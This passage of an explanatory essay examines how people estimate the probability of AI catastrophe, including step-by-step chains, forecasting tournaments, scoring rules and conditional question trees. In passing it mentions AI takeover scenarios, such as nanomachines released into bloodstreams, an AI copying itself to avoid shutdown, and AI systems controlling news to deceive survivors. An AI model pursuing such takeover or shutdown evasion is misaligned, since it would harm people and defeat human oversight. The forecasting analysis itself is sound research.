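The chain does help to locate a disagreement, though. Replacing only Carlsmith's third and fifth figures with Soares's raises the total from 5% to 27%, so most of the gap between them comes from how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could contain the unsafe ones. They could then argue about narrower questions, such as how governments would respond to a disaster. Carlsmith thought that if a rogue AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, governments would react drastically, perhaps even threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares pointed out that governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, even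 after the coronavirus pandemic. He agreed a disaster that bad might change their minds, but he didn't expect one. It would take an AI system capable enough to kill 50 million people but too weak to kill everyone, and he thought that range of ability was narrow.

### Why long chains give low totals

Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5% mostly reflected his method. People who want to look reasonably uncertain assign each step a probability near 50%. Three such probabilities multiply to 12.5%, and six to about 1.5%, whatever the subject.

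Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Silver's mistake was to leave the later hurdles at 50%. A candidate who has cleared three of them is probably much stronger than he first looked, so his chances at the fourth should be well above 50%. Trump won the nomination, though that alone doesn't prove Silver wrong, because things with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

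A chain about AI can have the same fault. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and estimated:

- a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents
- a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align them
- a 30% chance that better methods fail too
- a 40% chance that people don't shut AI down after a near miss
- an 80% chance that the AI systems are able to defeat humanity

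These probabilities multiply to 2.6%. He knew about the fallacy and said he had avoided it by assuming at each step that the earlier safeguards had failed. A MIRI researcher replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that saying so isn't enough, because people rarely adjust the later figures as far as they should.

If ordinary training fails, alignment is probably a hard problem, which makes better methods more likely to fail as well. In the most extreme case, there is a 70% chance that alignment is so easy that any method works and a 30% chance that it is so hard that none does. The chance that better methods fail after ordinary training has failed is then 100% instead of 30%, and the total rises from 2.6% to 8.6%. The blogger may have good reasons to expect better methods to succeed where ordinary training fails, but he needs those reasons to justify the lower figure.

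A chain also leaves out catastrophes that skip one of its steps. For example, people might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith guessed that such cases would add a percentage point or two to his total. He doubted that they made up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI, so by his own figures they explain little of the gap between 5% and 69%.

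The bias can also make doom look more likely if someone splits survival into steps. Soares imagined an argument that humanity will survive until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions held, which is the objection about skipped steps used in favor of optimism. For example, a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem.

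### Whether the risk really has many steps

Carlsmith also argued that some claims deserve a low probability because they require several separate things to happen. His example was being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought the case for AI catastrophe had at least two separate parts, since advanced AI has to arrive and then everyone has to die as a result. If one hidden cause links several steps, he would make that cause its own step. For example, Silver could have first asked whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, then estimated Trump's chances in each case.

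In the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, one forecaster wrote that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a border clash leading to war, and that making them consider each intermediate step usually lowers their estimates. However, he had never used more than four steps, and he had used them for geopolitical questions. Forecasters can check their results on those questions, but nobody has comparable results for AI catastrophe.

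The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, thinks people accept Soares's objection too readily. When a chain gives a low total, the method may be biased, but the risk may also really depend on many things going wrong. He felt social pressure to consider only the first explanation, and suggested dividing one's credence between them. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the chain is sound and the risk is 5%, and a 50% chance that it is badly biased and the risk is 40%. Her estimate should be

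0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%

This still requires judgement, since she has to get the 40% from somewhere, but it stops her from treating the objection as proof that the risk is high. Sempere leans towards thinking that the risk has many steps, and puts the probability of doom at around 10% by 2070.

Two comparisons give weak evidence about the size of the bias. Soares's total fell from 77% to 69% when he went from three steps to six, even though he was watching for the problem. Carlsmith's report included a three-step version that came to about 5%, as the six-step version had, but he already knew the six-step result, so the agreement isn't reassuring.

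### From 2.76% to 17.42% in 14 months

Liam Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, published every number behind his estimate. He had done the same in June 2025, as a mathematics student, in an Effective Altruism Forum post that gave 2.76%, which he revised to 3.38% later that month. Readers can therefore work out why his p(doom) rose more than sixfold from his first estimate.

Robins used Shapira's "Doom Train", a list of 11 claims that would each give someone a reason not to expect doom. A passenger stays on the train to the end only if she rejects all of them. Robins merged two claims and gave another no number, which left nine. He changed his mind about four:

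| | First version, June 2025 | Revised version, June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI doesn't arrive by 2040 | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| Intelligence makes AI morally good | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| People catch and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| AI doesn't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Inside view | 30.63% | 37.5% | 42.22% |
| Adjustment | Multiply by 0.09 | Multiply by 0.09 | Give superforecasters 60% of the weight |
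| Final p(doom) | 2.76% | 3.38% | 17.42% |

His calculation combines a chain with a second route. In the 2026 version, the chance that misaligned AI arrives and defeats humanity is

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 32.9%

The 0.8 in the middle is his probability that nobody manages to align superintelligence, and the three figures of 0.99 are his probabilities that other escapes, which he thinks very unlikely, won't happen. The other 9.3 points come from futures in which AI itself isn't the threat but peace doesn't follow, perhaps because someone uses AI to build a lasting dictatorship.

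The adjustments had much more effect than the steps. In 2025 Robins found his inside-view estimate of 37.5% far too high, so he multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't seem worried either. Together these multiply to 0.09, which lowered his estimate to 3.38% and would have reduced even certainty of doom to 9%. He called the multipliers Bayes factors (likelihood ratios), but Bayes factors multiply odds, not probabilities. Applying them to the odds would have given about 5.1%.

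By 2026 he had dropped two of the three adjustments. He now thought that humanity's survival so far was no evidence, because nobody could have been around to observe an earlier extinction. He also thought he had been naive about the silence of developers and officials, who in any case were no longer silent. He kept the superforecasters, whose median was a 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, and averaged their figure with his own:

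0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

With the old adjustment, his new inside view of AI would have raised the result from 2.76% to 3.8%. The rest of the increase, to 17.42%, came from his new opinion about whom to trust.

The decimals in Robins's estimate are useful only for checking his arithmetic, not for measuring risk. He calls the 60% weight "largely arbitrary", and a weight of 50% or 70% would have given 21.6% or 13.3%. He also mentions that he could have averaged logarithmically, which gives about 4.9% using log odds and the same 60% weight. The two figures he averaged also describe different events, since his own includes permanent dictatorships that kill few people.

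In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a debate recorded in July 2025 and published by Shapira, Robins raised his estimate from 3% to 8% by weakening his three adjustments. He said his 95% error bars ran from about 1 in 1,000 to 80 or 90%. When Shapira asked him to set the mathematics aside and use his intuition, he said 3%, the same as his initial calculation. Robins denied that he had chosen the adjustments to get the answer he wanted, and said his intuition had probably been using the same considerations all along. That may be true, but someone who gets 38% by multiplying and then adjusts it until it matches his intuition has learned little from the multiplication. Shapira warned him that the stops on the train aren't independent and that nobody should trust their product. He thought a good model would need something like 11,000 stops.

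### A tree that stalled on definitions

Before Robins could give a probability to one of Shapira's claims, "We have a safe AI development process", he had to reword it as a claim about whether people would catch a misaligned AGI in time. A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme where groups of newcomers work on research projects, had the same difficulty when it tried to draw a tree of the assumptions behind AI doom.

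The team divided the statement "Dangerous AI occurs" into two branches. The branch on what AI systems can do grew to about a dozen parts, including reasoning ability. The branch on the outside world had only two, helpful human policy and the continued capacity to develop AI. One member tried to extend the tree and found that nearly every new part raised a question about definitions, such as what counts as a goal, whether indifference to humans counts as misalignment, and which abilities make a system dangerous. He concluded that much of the usual argument consists of definitions that people treat as facts about the world, and that assigning a probability to a definition only expresses an intuition as a number.

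Two people who use "goal" differently can misunderstand each other as Alice and Bob did, and multiplying that step's probability by five others hides the misunderstanding. The remedy is to replace each such step with something people could in principle observe, as Carlsmith did when he specified $1 trillion of damage in his fourth step.

The team member then designed a replacement that starts from the world instead of the AI. In his version, p(doom) is the probability that dangerous conditions can change, times the probability that AI is powerful enough to change them, times the probability that they get worse faster than people can repair them. The first two probabilities are close to 1 under his definitions, by which recommendation algorithms already count as harmful. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the third, which brings the formula close to a single estimate again. He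 also removed the threshold for how bad things must become, because any threshold is debatable. Without one, slow damage that never threatens anyone's survival could count as doom.

### Adding up separate routes

Many people now divide AI catastrophe into four types. Misaligned AI systems could take over. Someone could misuse AI to cause mass death, for example with a biological weapon. A small group could use AI to seize power permanently. Finally, people could slowly hand over their work and decisions to AI until they can't take them back, which researchers call gradual disempowerment.

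Published estimates rarely give a separate figure for each. Bentham's Bulldog and Robins come fairly close:

| Route | Bentham's Bulldog | Robins's inside view in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over | 2.6% | 32.9% |
| People use AI to cause extinction or seize power permanently | About 8% | Part of 9.3% |
| Gradual disempowerment | No figure | Part of the same 9.3%, if people end up badly off |

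Bentham's Bulldog gives 2.6% as his p(doom), but he uses the term only for misaligned AI, so the number leaves out about three quarters of the danger he sees. Robins, by contrast, expects more than three quarters of the danger to come from misaligned AI.

Adding such figures is correct only if no future belongs to two routes. Suppose a general uses AI to carry out a coup, and the AI system later pushes him aside and rules alone. Both the coup and the AI takeover permanently change who is in charge, so a careless forecaster might count this future twice. She needs a rule, such as classifying each future by who holds power at the end. For two routes, the general formula is

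P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The correction is small for Bentham's Bulldog, whose total must lie between 8% and 10.6%, but it is large for someone who gives each route a high probability. For example, a person who gives 30% to misaligned takeover and 20% to each of the other three routes gets 90% by adding them. If the four are independent, the chance of at least one is 64%.

A list of routes can also raise an estimate without any double counting. In a study Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994, people put the probability that a random death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Others gave separate probabilities for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, and these added up to 73%. Each item on a list brings its own examples to mind, and people assign it some probability of its own. Some people showed the opposite effect in the experiments that Ingendahl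 and colleagues reanalysed, so the direction isn't certain. A forecaster can check for the effect by estimating the total first and comparing it with the sum of the parts.

She may also leave routes out. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* points out that the blogger's chain omits gradual disempowerment and the possibility that a single rogue system threatens humanity while most other AI systems remain aligned. Adding an "other" category helps less than one might hope. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was the cause. When the researchers removed several of the main causes from the list, the share for "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to about 47%, but people put it at 14%. They largely overlooked the causes that weren't listed, even though they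 knew far more about cars than anyone knows about superintelligence.

Unknown routes can lead to survival as well. Soares says that most of his hope comes from some surprise he hasn't thought of.

### What stories add

A scenario such as *AI 2027* follows one path and has to specify who does what and in which order. This can expose gaps that a list of probabilities hides. In one of Soares's examples, AI-designed nanomachines spread silently until they are in every human bloodstream, then kill everyone at once. Carlsmith replied that he found takeover stories harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology or almost unlimited hacking, and that stories relying on persuasion, economic power or captured conventional weapons seemed less convincing to him. A reader could learn from this that her estimate for Carlsmith's fifth step depends on whether AI could invent such technologies quickly,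 which she might not have noticed while choosing between 40% and 95%.

However, a scenario is a poor guide to how likely its ending is. If it contains ten developments and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of happening. Each added detail lowers that figure, but a plausible detail can make the scenario seem more likely, as adding an earthquake in California did in Tversky and Kahneman's flood experiment.

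The scenario is also only one of many ways AI could take over, so showing that the nanomachines wouldn't work lowers the total probability only slightly. Making them sound plausible raises it only slightly too, unless the story reveals a kind of danger that the listener hadn't considered.

Harms instead tries to tell a concrete story in which the development of superintelligence goes well, without fudging or assuming a mysterious breakthrough. He fails, and says that in this sense his p(doom) is 100%. His failure is some evidence that nobody has a good plan, but weaker evidence that things will go badly, because people have often solved problems in ways that nobody could have described beforehand.

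Detailed stories of doom are also more common than detailed stories of survival. Sempere argues that a small and clever community has spent years developing arguments for AI catastrophe, while nobody has put comparable effort into the case against it. People who find the idea absurd work on other things. A newcomer will therefore meet detailed accounts of doom and mostly hasty objections, even if the objections are right. Before a vivid takeover scenario changes her estimate, she could try writing an equally detailed one in which humanity survives, and see which needs more luck.

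## Checking estimates that may never be settled

Forecasters normally check their accuracy by comparing their probabilities with what happens. Nobody can do this properly for human extinction, because people will be around to see the result only if humanity survives. A p(doom) could therefore be far too low without anyone ever being able to prove it.

### Why zero gets the best score

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one person puts extinction by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 50%. If humanity survives, their penalties are 0.0001 and 0.25. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be alive to calculate the penalties, which would be about 0.98 and 0.25.

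For ordinary events, people do best under this score by being honest. Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance, and who reports the probability r, expects a penalty of

0.2 × (1 − r)² + 0.8 × r²

This is smallest when r is 20%. For extinction, the first term disappears because there are no scores if extinction happens. That leaves 0.8 × r², which is smallest when r is zero. She therefore gets the best score by reporting no risk, however worried she is.

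Few people would cheat like this on purpose, but reputations favor low estimates in the same way. Someone who said 50% looks a little more foolish after every uneventful year, while only a near miss could make a 1% estimate look careless.

Feedback on long-range forecasts is also slow, as *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) points out, and good stand-ins for the distant outcome are hard to find. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, collected long-range forecasts about world politics in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed them in 2022 and 2023 in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, and found that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. These forecasts concerned events short of human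 extinction, and checking them still took a quarter of a century.

### Bets and prediction markets

Betting has the same flaw. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract for 5 cents that pays $1 if humans go extinct by 2100. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% should find this a bargain, but she could never spend the dollar. If she takes the other side, she pays 95 cents now and receives $1 if humanity survives, so she gains 5 cents in every future where she can use money. She therefore does better betting against her own belief, and if everyone reasoned this way, the price would fall towards zero.

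The long wait distorts the price in the opposite direction. Turning 95 cents into $1 by 2100 is a return of about 0.07% a year, less than most savings accounts pay. Hardly anyone would tie up money for that, so a price that is too high might not fall either. The 5-cent price is therefore very weak evidence of what traders believe.

People who expect doom can bet on it by taking the money in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hadn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Each can benefit if he is right, because Yudkowsky can spend the money before the world ends and Caplan gets paid if it doesn't.

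But even this bet doesn't directly reveal a probability, because it is also a loan. If Yudkowsky's money would otherwise only keep up with inflation, the terms are good for him if he thinks doom by 2030 is more than 50% likely. If he could invest it at 3% above inflation, that threshold falls to about 27%. At 5.5% above inflation, he would come out slightly ahead even if he thought there was no danger. The lender also has to trust the borrower to repay after 13 years, which limits how much anyone would stake.

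### Outcomes that survivors could judge

Extinction is the extreme case, because no one would be left to check the forecasts. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people who could check them, and an AI takeover could also leave people alive who knew it had happened.

Let s be the chance that someone is able and free to score the forecasts after a catastrophe. A person whose real credence is p then gets the best expected Brier score by reporting

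ps / (ps + 1 − p)

If a forecaster believes the probability of doom is 20%, the report with the best expected score depends on s, the chance that the forecast will be scored if doom happens. The best report is 20% if s is 1, 11% if s is 0.5, 2.4% if s is 0.1 and 0% if s is 0. A forecast of takeover is easier to check than one of extinction because there may be survivors to score it, but it is still biased downwards if forecasters doubt that an honest tournament would survive the takeover. AI systems that controlled the news might also persuade survivors that humans were still in charge.

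People alive in 2100 couldn't confirm that humanity had permanently lost control of its future. They could only check what had happened by then, such as whether elected governments still controlled their armies.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get careful estimates despite these difficulties. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI or other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others from their own group, then joined teams that mixed experts with superforecasters, and finally read another mixed team's arguments. They could change their forecasts along the way.

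The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For dates after 2030, it rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast, since it couldn't wait for the results.

Rose Hadshar gives the medians for AI in a summary written with the institute. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, and catastrophe that more than 10% of humanity died within five years.

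| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The medians for extinction differed by a factor of 200 for 2030 but only about eight for 2100. Individual answers across the tournament varied far more than the medians. Seven people, six of them superforecasters, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%, and the highest was about 92%.

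Four months of discussion changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, especially when the result was unlikely to embarrass them. Those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were. This is consistent with the explanation, but also with a sincere belief that AI is fairly harmless until it becomes very powerful.

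Participants who commented on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gave more mundane explanations. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for replies, and by then had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wanted live calls instead of comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and one reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, so their 3% estimate doesn't fairly represent what specialists thought.

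The estimates are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

The method that the institute used for distant dates is called reciprocal scoring. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe how to run it:

1. Recruit people with a record of accurate forecasts and split them into two groups that can't confer.
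2. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other group.
3. Compare each prediction with that median and pay larger prizes for smaller squared differences.

Forecasters can be scored on how well they guess another group's estimates, without waiting for the event. The hope is that forecasters who expect the other group to look for the truth will look for it too, since that is the best way to guess what the group will say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

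Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other could settle on an answer other than their best estimate. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these answers is stable, because anyone who departs from it alone loses the prize. The two answers that take less effort stop being stable if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, because they then have to do it too to match her.

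The method also gives people a reason to ignore evidence that only they have seen. To counter this, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of a team's 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so anyone who has read it can safely assume that the other team knows about it.

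An experiment tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast things like the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. Some competed for $100 prizes under the Brier score. Others competed for the same prizes under reciprocal scoring, by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The rest could win the money in a lottery regardless of their accuracy. The median errors under the two scoring methods were almost identical, and both were clearly smaller than in the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of values that people thought possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than the Brier score.

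This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring gets people to make an effort, but weaker evidence about how well it would work for questions about extinction. Someone can use today's oil price to guess both the price at the end of the month and what superforecasters will predict. There is no comparable starting point for guessing both the true risk of extinction and other people's opinions about it.

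#### If both groups are wrong

Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of extinction, but both groups share a blind spot and have medians of 1%. Anyone who writes 1% gets a perfect score, while someone who has noticed the mistake and writes 10% gets a penalty of 0.0081. The scoring therefore rewards agreement with the other group, whether or not that group is right.

The paper's mathematical model rules out a shared bias because it assumes that each person's information is independent and correct on average. Karger and colleagues argue that people with strong track records are unlikely to share a bias. But those records come mostly from questions that settled within a year or two, so they are weak evidence against a shared blind spot about a technology nobody has seen.

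Participants in the 2022 tournament gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of other people's forecasts, so they could be candid without lowering their scores. But for dates after 2030, the scoring gave them no direct reason to make their own forecasts accurate.

The people who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the reciprocal score, had a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, though that fifth was only five people.

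The superforecasters' higher scores don't necessarily show that better judges see less danger. Hadshar points out that superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting what experts would say. The superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have talked to each other a lot. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, so when most of the group gives low numbers, anyone with a low number who makes that assumption will score well without knowing anything special about AI.

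Reciprocal scores may still help to identify good forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe five kinds of clue to forecasting skill that organisers can use when questions take years to settle, including measures based on other people's forecasts. These clues bear on a forecaster's general skill, but they can't confirm her estimate of the probability of extinction.

### When a forecast of votes became a probability

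In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute got into trouble by asking people to predict other people's answers. It had started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that repeatedly asks the same people for forecasts about AI. The institute says the panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

An early survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. It asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose the rapid scenario. The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

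Predicting that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid is different from giving rapid progress a 23% chance. Suppose Gita is sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Hugo thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both answer 23%. Hugo is certain that the share won't be 23%, but the institute scored answers by squared error, so his best answer is the average of the results he expects. Nobody could tell from Gita's answer that she gives rapid progress no chance.

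A reader spotted the problem in November, and the blogger titotal then published a detailed explanation. A superforecaster on the panel admitted he had misread the question as asking for a probability, and others may have done the same. If so, the 23% averages answers to different questions, and no later correction could separate them.

In December the institute changed the wording in the report and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel. Both now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. A member of the team defended the question itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but the institute can count votes and reward whoever predicted them best. He also said that the report's main findings were based on several other questions.

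That is a fair defence of asking about votes, but the institute could have asked for the probability as well, as titotal suggested. Comparing the two answers would also have shown how far people trusted the panel to recognise rapid progress.

### The first 38 results

Some of the 2022 tournament's questions were about the near future, and by mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172. It published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance.

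Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
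| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the superforecasters and the experts expected clean technology to advance faster than it did, so they didn't underestimate the pace of change everywhere. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

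#### What the results say about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between how well participants did on the 38 questions and how worried they were about existential risk. Their track record therefore does not yet show whom to believe about extinction.

The AI results give reason to distrust the superforecasters' expectations about the speed of progress. But the four misses are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be, because rapid improvement in language models explains most of them. Someone who misjudged how soon AI would win a mathematics medal could also still be right that it won't kill everyone.

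The tournament's follow-up survey suggests how much the speed of AI progress could change the superforecasters' estimates. Those who answered gave a median probability of 0.225% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and 1% when asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. If the surprises since 2022 convinced them that AGI was certain to arrive by then, and they stuck to their earlier answers, their estimate would rise to about 1%. The AI experts who answered went from 2% to 6% on the same assumption, so the two groups' estimates would still be far apart.

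The 38 questions also couldn't test how well forecasters estimate very small probabilities. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat simple formulas that assumed no change or continued the current trend, but those formulas are useless for predicting the first event of its kind.

Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the experts' 3%. Survival has a probability of 99.62% if the superforecasters are right and 97% if the experts are, a likelihood ratio of less than 1.03. Observing 100 independent planets facing the same risk, instead of only one, would make the estimates easier to tell apart. The chance that all 100 survived would be about 68% if the superforecasters were right and 5% if the experts were.

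### Smaller harms with dates

One replacement for p(doom) is a set of questions about harms that humanity would survive, each with a deadline. LEAP asked several such questions in its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The main one was whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public's figure was 35%.

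Here the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts, whereas in the tournament the experts were more worried about extinction. People who doubt that AI will kill everyone can still expect it to do serious damage.

Both groups also gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives very roughly a 31% chance by 2035 for experts and 35% for superforecasters. A Brier score works well for forecasts like these, and most of the people who made them will still be alive when the forecasts can be scored.

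The panel also forecast catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts' medians depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

| AI-related catastrophe | If progress is slow up to 2030 | If progress is rapid up to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks. Separate estimates for each scenario are more useful than a single average, because in 2030 readers will have a good idea of which scenario applies. Comparing these estimates with the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 wouldn't show that experts had become less worried, because different people answered and the earlier question didn't specify a scenario.

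Precisely worded questions can exclude events that closely resemble the ones they describe. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

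The question about major harm has the opposite weakness. Forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and some mentioned transport accidents. If faulty software caused a train crash that killed 50 people, the answer would be yes, but we would have learned little about whether AI systems might take over the world.

### Looking for informative early events

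The institute has tried to find early events that would help people estimate the risk of extinction. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*. They asked each person for the probability that AI causes extinction by 2100, then for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate a lot. The answers form a tree in which each event makes later ones more or less likely. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with written rules for settling each one.

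They then measured how much a forecaster could expect to learn from each question. Call extinction U and the earlier event c. The value of a question is

P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For a new probability q and an old probability p, it is

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

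A question therefore scores well if a forecaster thinks the answer could change her mind a lot and also thinks that answer reasonably likely. To compare people who start from different estimates, the researchers divide the value by the most that anyone could learn, which is the entropy of U:

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Suppose someone puts AI extinction at 10%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system will be caught trying to seize power before 2035. If that happens she would go up to 30%, and if it doesn't she would go down to 5%. Using logarithms in base 2, the divergences are about 0.222 and 0.024 bits, so the value of the question is

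0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024 ≈ 0.064 bits

The entropy of a 10% estimate is 0.469 bits. By 2035 she can expect to have resolved about 14% of her uncertainty.

Questions about unlikely events usually score badly, even when the events would be alarming. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris figures for the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration. On those figures, the question of whether AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown is worth about 0.0002 bits, because the sceptics thought this only 1% likely. That is still nearly 2% of their uncertainty, which is small because their p(doom) started at 0.1%.

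Eight superforecasters rated the questions. The most informative was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be inadequate, which resolved about 6.3% of their uncertainty on average. The second, at about 3.6%, was whether AI systems in some country would cut people off from basic rights by 2030, for example by stopping at least 5% of citizens from voting in a national election. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites resolved less than 0.3%. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

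Interviewing experts therefore seems to produce better questions, but there were only eight raters, and they spent at most a minute on each forecast. The method also relies on their guesses about how they would react. If they are wrong about which events are warning signs, it will rank the wrong questions highly. The institute plans to check from 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has opened ten of the questions to the public, with an end date of July 2100.

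A reader of *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the study, was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot (a smaller disaster or near miss that reveals the danger). He thought a frightening incident might lower the risk by making governments take it seriously. The experts could still be right, because an incident is also evidence that AI is dangerous, and that may outweigh the benefit of a stronger response. But their figures can't show how much the response would reduce the risk. Someone whose p(doom) rises from 10% to 20% after an incident might have gone to 30% if she had expected governments to ignore it.

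## Exchanging numbers between people

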